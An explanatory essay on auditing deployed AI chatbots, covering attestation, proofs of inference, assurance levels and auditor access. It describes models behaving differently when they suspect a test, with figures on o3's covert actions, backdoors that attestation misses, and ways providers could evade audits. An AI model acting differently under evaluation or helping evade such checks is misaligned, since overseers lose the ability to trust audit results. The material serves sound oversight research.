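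If a provider uses a cheaper model for a tenth of requests, almost every block of those answers should fail the check. Checking one block in each of 29 random requests would give a 95% chance of catching the substitution. A provider that alters a single block is harder to catch, because the customer has to check that particular block.

AFTune can also check fine-tuning, so a company could show that it fine-tuned an approved model on the agreed data. The provider records blocks of training steps as well as layers. If the provider tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks ten, the customer has about a 65% chance of detecting it. Recording the evidence slowed fine-tuning by 11% to 36% for two language models, depending on the model and block size.

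The check has to allow for harmless rounding differences between machines, and a dishonest provider can hide small changes within that allowance. Jin and colleagues found that when models answered questions using bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the allowance had to be so wide that the check was unreliable. Using 32-bit numbers reduced the differences by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but it doubles the memory the weights occupy.

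Recording can take even less computing time if the checker examines less of the network. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes checking one path through the network at a time. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the provider needed 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a calculation, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by an older system. However, each check reveals the weights along its path and does not test the rest of the network.

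| Method | What it establishes | Extra cost | What the checker has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested GPU | Approved software started on a genuine chip and reported the hash of the weights | About 1–3% when well configured | The chip maker, the chip's physical security and whoever reviewed the software |
| FlashProve | The committed model produces the tokens checked | 70–95 times the GPU time | The cryptography and the program that checks proofs |
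| Sable | The committed open model produced the whole reply | 41–50 times the computing time | The cryptography and the program that checks proofs |
| AFTune | The sampled blocks match the committed weights, within a tolerance | 11–36% for fine-tuning | The enclave that recomputes the blocks, and the secrecy of the sample until the provider has committed |

Of these methods, GPU attestation is the only one a provider could apply to every answer in everyday service without much expense. Proofs are more useful for spot checks, especially when the checker has reason to doubt the hardware.

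### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

In 2025, researchers published several attacks that work against enclaves when the attacker has physical access to the machine. In some, a cheap device placed between the processor and its memory let the researchers recover the keys that sign attestations. A provider with such a key could produce a valid signature for software and weights it had never run. Schnabl and colleagues cite another 2025 attack, which targets how enclaves address their memory.

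Chip makers fixed some weaknesses with updates, but they usually responded to attacks that used added devices by saying their products are not designed to withstand them. Nvidia had already taken this position on the H100. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* quotes an Nvidia document that lists "Sophisticated Physical attacks" as out of scope.

That limit is reasonable for a hospital that rents a cloud company's machines and worries about remote hackers, but much less so for an audit, because the audited company may own the machines. Its technicians could then open them in private and take as long as they need. An auditor should therefore ask who controls the building as well as which chip the machines use. A physical attack is much less likely if the bank rents its machines from a cloud company that gains nothing from a false certificate than if the model's developer runs its own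 data centre.

Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers. A reader who requires all the records to agree is then protected against a flaw in one product. But the developer has to load its weights into every enclave, so a flaw in any enclave could expose them.

### When the answer changes outside the enclave

Suppose the hardware works perfectly, and the bank runs version 4 in an enclave that signs a record for every answer. The bank's router, system prompt, filter and app are still outside the enclave.

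| What happens outside | What the enclave signs | How somebody could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The app cuts a 208-word answer to 150 words | The full answer | By comparing the record with the screen |
| A filter replaces the answer with a stock reply | The original answer | By comparing the record with the screen |
| The router sends the question to a cheaper model | Nothing | By expecting a record for every answer |
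| The bank adds a new system prompt | The longer input that the enclave received | By comparing it with the prompt in the audit |

Every record in the table is genuine, but the customer still doesn't get what the auditor approved. A FlashProve proof wouldn't expose the trimming either if the app only cut off the end of the reply, because a shortened reply still passes.

The system prompt could be a problem even in the original design. In Schnabl and colleagues' tests, the marking program supplied its own instructions, such as telling the model it was a professional summariser. The published result therefore applies to the weights under those instructions, but a bank could send the same enclave very different ones.

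The records would still help somebody who compared them with what reached the customer. That comparison has to run on software the bank doesn't control, or an auditor has to do it herself through ordinary customer accounts. The bank's app would be the obvious place to run it, but the app also trims the answers, and a dishonest bank could make it display a green tick every time.

Recent failures show how much an enclave's protection depends on the rest of the system. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes several at companies that use enclaves to keep customers' questions private. In one, attackers got in through a monitoring system outside the protected area and reached a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At another service, four volunteer reviews had missed a flaw that let an intermediary between customers and the enclave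 read the answers by replacing the key used to encrypt them.

In a third case, the software serving the model inside the enclave had a channel for updating weights that could also run incoming data as code, and the company had not set a password for it. An attacker used the channel to run malicious code. The measurement describes the software at launch, so a customer who checked the attestation would have seen nothing wrong. Approved software must therefore either be unable to load new code or record when it does.

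### Extending the boundary to the user

Attestation proves what ran within a boundary, so a certificate for delivered answers needs a boundary that reaches the user. The bank could start by moving its router, system prompt and filter into the enclave, where any change to them would change the measurement or another signed hash. The bank has replaced its system prompt four times since March, and each replacement would have broken the match with the certificate the same day. The bank could no longer change the prompt unnoticed, though somebody would still have to decide whether the new prompt mattered.

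Moving everything into the enclave gives reviewers more software to read and attackers more to exploit. Bicakci's design for assessing grant applications shows how to deal with a component that stays outside. Software outside the enclave cleans each application by removing hidden text that might contain instructions to the model, and records a hash before and after cleaning. If the cleaning is deterministic, an auditor with the original application can repeat it and compare the hashes. The enclave signs a record that links both hashes to the model, the scoring rules and the assessment.

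The bank could treat trimming the same way. The app would have to follow a published rule, such as showing the first 150 words, so that anyone with the signed answer could work out what the customer should have seen. The auditor could then test the trimmed answers. The last step, from the app to the screen, would still rely on the customer's phone or on an auditor who looks at one.

Attestation doesn't establish that a program is safe, even when the attested boundary includes the screen. Bicakci separates the claim that an approved model processed an unaltered application from the claim that it made a good decision, and attestation supports only the first. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) similarly argue in *AI Identity* that, for software agents, verifying which process is running doesn't guarantee what it will do next.

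Hiding the questions from the developer doesn't stop the model from recognising a test. A backdoor in the weights would also go undetected, because the hash of the deployed weights would match that of the audited file. In the prototype's toxicity test, the model produced toxic text in 2.4% of cases. The enclave would validly sign that result and every toxic answer the model later gave to a customer.

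## Combining the four kinds of evidence

If the bank ran its whole chatbot in an enclave, signed records could show that the audited model was still answering customers, but somebody would have to read the answers to find out whether they were harmful. Certifying the delivered answers therefore requires more than one of the four kinds of evidence.

In the table, evidence "detects" a difference between tested and delivered behaviour if a competent auditor using that evidence would normally find the difference. Evidence "limits" a difference if it reveals only some forms of the difference or makes the difference harder to hide. Otherwise, the evidence "misses" the difference.

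| Difference | Output audit | Pipeline inspection | Weight access | Compute attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A later component changes the output | Detects at the user's end; misses at the API | Detects, if the records cover the whole chain | Misses | Limits: covers only components inside the attested boundary |
| The system treats auditors differently | Limits, with ordinary accounts and realistic questions; misses through an audit interface | Limits: finds a written rule, but not a model that recognises tests | Limits: can find signs that the model suspects a test, but not a rule in the software | Limits: can show that both groups got the same software and weights |
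| Another model answers | Limits: catches most crude swaps, but can miss a similar model or a small share of answers | Detects, if the logs are true | Misses | Detects, if every answer must have a signed record |
| The system changes after the audit | Limits, if the auditor repeats the tests | Detects, if the configuration history is complete | Misses | Detects changes to whatever it covers, but not whether they matter |

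Weight access doesn't reveal three of the four differences. Many auditors still press hard for it because they want to find behaviour that their questions wouldn't bring out. Attestation makes those findings relevant to customers because it can show that the answers they receive come from the weight file the auditor studied.

None of the four fully detects a system that treats auditors differently, because a model can do so without any written rule.

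A second check helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. If two checks each miss a substituted model 20% of the time and their failures are independent, both miss it only 4% of the time. But if both rely on the model name that the developer's API returns, both miss the substitution when that name is false, and the second check adds nothing. An auditor should therefore prefer evidence controlled by different parties, such as the bank's logs, the developer's invoices, the chip maker's signature and her own ordinary accounts.

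### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for stating how much confidence an audit of a leading AI company deserves. A higher level means more confidence in the audit's conclusion, whatever that conclusion is, so an auditor could have very high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
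|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | API access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal information | Private tests, limited attacks on the safeguards, interviews with key staff | Possible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to models' internals; sample logs; safety documents; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests; longer attacks; statistical checks that the audited and deployed models match | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
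| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring; study of the models' internals; review of major decisions as the company makes them | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all systems; access to physical facilities | Hardware attestation, unannounced inspections, several independent teams, destructive tests of sample chips | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

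Only the upper two levels aim to detect deliberate deception. At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. At AAL-2, they gather their own evidence, but they assume that their samples are representative and that the company isn't deceiving them. These assumptions are harmless when the problem is carelessness, because a careless company doesn't clean up the sampled files in particular. But a dishonest company that knows which areas the auditor will sample can prepare those files in advance. At AAL-3, the auditor may look anywhere, over several years, so the company can't prepare a few files and neglect the rest.

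AAL-3 still relies on the monitoring equipment working as intended and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. At AAL-4, auditors test the monitoring itself by attacking it. Brundage and colleagues considered this level infeasible when they wrote, and compared it to verifying compliance with an arms control treaty.

Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the upper levels. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors at AAL-2 still assume that the company is honest.

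Companies needn't adopt the measures in order of level, though. Hardware attestation belongs to AAL-4, but it now slows a well-configured service by only a few percent, so a company could adopt it long before it was ready for the rest of AAL-4. The levels also describe confidence about a company's overall risk, so an AAL-3 audit of the model's developer wouldn't show that the bank's app trims answers.

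### Certifying the bank's chatbot for a year

Suppose the bank wants a certificate that during 2027 its app will give harmful answers to fewer than 0.1% of customers' questions. A sensible starting point is OpenAI's May 2026 advice to outside evaluators, which emphasises that what a model can do depends on the tools, memory and other software around it. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares testing the model alone to crash-testing an engine instead of a car. The auditor therefore begins by testing the whole app.

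| Evidence | What the auditor does | Claim it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tests at the user's end | Sends 3,000 randomly drawn customer questions through ordinary accounts in January and finds no harmful answers | In January, the app failed on fewer than 0.1% of such questions, with 95% confidence |
| Configuration records | Compares the logged settings for customers' requests with those for her own | Customers' requests took the same path as hers |
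| Weight study | Searches version 4 for hidden behaviour and measures how it changes when it suspects a test | The methods she lists found no hidden behaviour and no large change |
| Attestation | Requires a signed record for every answer | The model and software she tested are still the ones in use |
| Repeat checks | Tests again every month and after each relevant change | The app also passed on the later dates |

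The auditor should have a program check the configuration of every request in the log, rather than a sample. If she compares 300 random log entries and all match, up to 1% of requests could still have taken another path. If every answer on that path were harmful, the overall failure rate would be about 1.1%, eleven times the limit. Checking the whole log is practical because a program can compare settings far faster than a person can judge advice.

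The weight study is the hardest to arrange, because the bank doesn't own the weights and the developer would have to give the auditor access. But one study could serve every company that uses version 4. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes the kind of experiment she could run. Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model while it worked. When they removed reasoning about being in an evaluation, the share of runs with covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the share fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor can't do this through an ordinary API, which doesn't let her edit the model's reasoning.

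If money is short, the bank should drop the weight study first. The auditor is using customers' own questions and ordinary accounts, so the model has few cues that it is being tested, and a hidden behaviour that no customer triggers wouldn't change the failure rate. Without the weight study, the certificate would have to leave out any claim about hidden behaviour. The order of cuts would be different for a certificate about sabotage or weapons, because real conversations contain few useful examples.

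The auditor can use attestation to learn when to test again. The bank changed its system prompt four times between March and November, a rate of about six times a year. If the prompt is inside the attested boundary, the certificate should lapse at each change until she has tested the new version. Six retests and the original test come to 21,000 answers. If two reviewers each spend two minutes on every answer, that's 1,400 hours of reading. To reduce this work, the bank might decide to change its prompt less often.

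She can't rely on those retests alone, because customers' questions can change even if the software stays the same, for example after interest rates jump. So she also tests 250 new questions each month. If the failure rate rises to 1% in some month, she has a 92% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer in that month's test.

The certificate must also state whether its limit applies to the year as a whole or to each month. If the app failed on 1% of questions in June and on none in the other months, the average for the year would be about 0.08%, assuming equal traffic. The bank would meet an annual limit of 0.1% even though June's customers received harmful answers at ten times that rate. Twelve clean monthly samples of 250 answers support only the annual claim. For a monthly limit of 0.1%, she would need at least 3,000 clean answers every month.

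### When cheating pays

An audit that catches a dishonest company only some of the time may still keep it honest. A company that cares only about money will cheat as long as:

gain > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose the bank could save $20 million by secretly sending most customers to a cheaper model than the certified one, and the only penalty is a $1 million fine. Even if audits were certain to detect the switch, the bank would come out $19 million ahead, so better audits can't solve this. The penalty has to be larger, and most of the increase has to come from something other than the fine.

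| What the bank loses if caught | Total | Cheating stops paying once the chance of detection exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A $1 million fine | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| The fine and $49 million in compensation to customers | $50 million | 40% |
| The fine, the compensation and $50 million in profit while the service is suspended | $100 million | 20% |

If audits alone would catch the bank 10% of the time, its expected loss is $10 million even in the last row, and cheating still pays. If legal protection for employees who report fraud raised that chance to 30%, the expected loss would be $30 million. Whistleblowers are well placed to expose this kind of cheating, since at least one engineer has to write the routing rule. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying them bounties. Whistleblowers would be less help with a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test, because there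 may be nobody in the company who knows about it.

Liability depends on customers proving what happened, and signed records would help them do that. But certification can weaken liability. Fathom promotes a system in which AI companies that opt in to checks by licensed verifiers earn "a trusted signal" and "legal clarity". If that clarity reduced the bank's compensation bill from $49 million to $9 million, the chance of detection needed in the last row would rise from 20% to 33%. A law that offers such protection should withdraw it from any company that deceived its verifier.

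Losing business can hurt a company even without a court case. In a conversation for Lawfare, Brundage discussed insurance, procurement and investor pressure as ways to make companies accept audits. For instance, an insurer might refuse to cover a bank whose certificate had lapsed, or a government might stop buying from that bank.

The formula's weakness is that companies act on the chance of detection they expect. Volkswagen's defeat device has cost it more than €32 billion, but the risk of such a loss would not have deterred anyone who thought regulators would never find out. The person who decides to cheat may also collect a bonus and leave before the company pays.

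Penalties cannot deter an accident such as a caching bug, and they may make accidents worse if engineers become afraid to report them. Regulators should therefore reserve heavy penalties for concealment and be lenient with companies that promptly disclose faults.

### The dispute over depth of access

More access would help auditors find some of these problems, but companies and auditors disagree about how much to require. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often have limited model access, information and time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate access" without specifying what that means in practice.

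Apollo Research, writing with Brundage's organisation AVERI, wants evaluators to receive at least the model's raw reasoning, its activations, permission to fine-tune it, and versions with weaker safeguards. It also wants outside testers to get access equivalent to what a company's own testers had, unless the company can show that outside testers don't need it. Apollo is in the business of testing models and would benefit from this rule. But its experiment on o3 supports the claim that some questions about deception can't be answered with API access alone.

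The companies start from the risk of leaks. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and weights. Assessors should have to show that they can protect confidential information before they receive it. NTIA's *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, a summary from the US Commerce Department, adds a risk to the public's privacy. For example, an auditor who checks a lending system for discrimination may need applicants' personal data.

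Both sides could accept "the minimum necessary", since no auditor needs access that is irrelevant to her conclusion, but they differ over who decides what is necessary. The Forum's approach leaves that decision largely to the company, so an auditor who wants more access has to argue for it without having seen what she is missing. Apollo's parity rule puts the burden on the company, which knows what its own testers used. Apollo's rule seems better, provided someone independent can settle disputes quickly. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason.

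Technology can reduce the conflict over secrecy. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators have secrets too, chiefly their unused test questions, and calls for arrangements that protect both sides. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to Google's staff, the company cannot see the evaluator's prompts. Anthropic and the UK's AISI have tried using secure hardware to protect both sides' secrets during evaluations, but by January 2026 they had done so only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

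Secure hardware doesn't address the worry that auditors with deep access will grow too close to the company. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators with access comparable to that of the company's risk teams and the right to publish. Anthropic could remove sensitive or proprietary information, but not a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law, who called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". It also cites Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He warned that auditors who go for drinks with the staff find it harder to criticise them. But he also argued that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are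 as useless to them as none.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds a similar problem in the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. He objects that the rules cannot stop the hope of future access from shaping an evaluator's present findings, and that they do not cover pending job offers. Evaluators can also depend on the company for money. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, notes that OpenAI covered the computing costs when outsiders investigated its agents. AAL-3 would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

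These worries lead some researchers to prefer many testers with less access. The Knight Institute's *Responsible AI regulation supporting independent researchers* reports that 34 specialists called for legal protection for outside researchers and proper channels for reporting flaws. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research* argues that a safe harbour protecting good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account bans would make evaluations more numerous, diverse and independent. Such researchers don't need an invitation, so the company can't exclude them from later evaluations by withholding one.

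Many outside testers can be more likely to find a flaw than one auditor with deep access. Suppose, for illustration, that the auditor has a 60% chance of finding a flaw and each of 20 outside testers has a 10% chance. If the testers work independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them finds it. That chance is lower if they all try the same published attacks, and it is zero if the flaw shows only in the model's activations, which they can't see.

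Outside testers may also see more typical behaviour than embedded evaluators do. Krywko reports that Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The models' answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but an embedded evaluator who looks like an employee could get slightly better behaviour than customers do. Chiodo therefore wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when nothing in its input suggests that anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random sampling can't reveal new problems before they happen.

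In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) describes a trade-off between access and credibility, and argues that no single method works alone. The right balance depends on the claim being audited. For the bank's failure rate, protected outside testers and complete logs are more useful than access to the weights, which fits Goyal and colleagues' results on comparing group averages. For a claim that a model isn't concealing dangerous behaviour, a few auditors need deep access, and outsiders need the right to test the public product and contradict the auditors.

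Deep access is also of little use if the law requires auditors to check the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of assessment could protect AI companies more than people. Its example is New York City's hiring law, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, a problem that even full access to model weights and logs couldn't have fixed.
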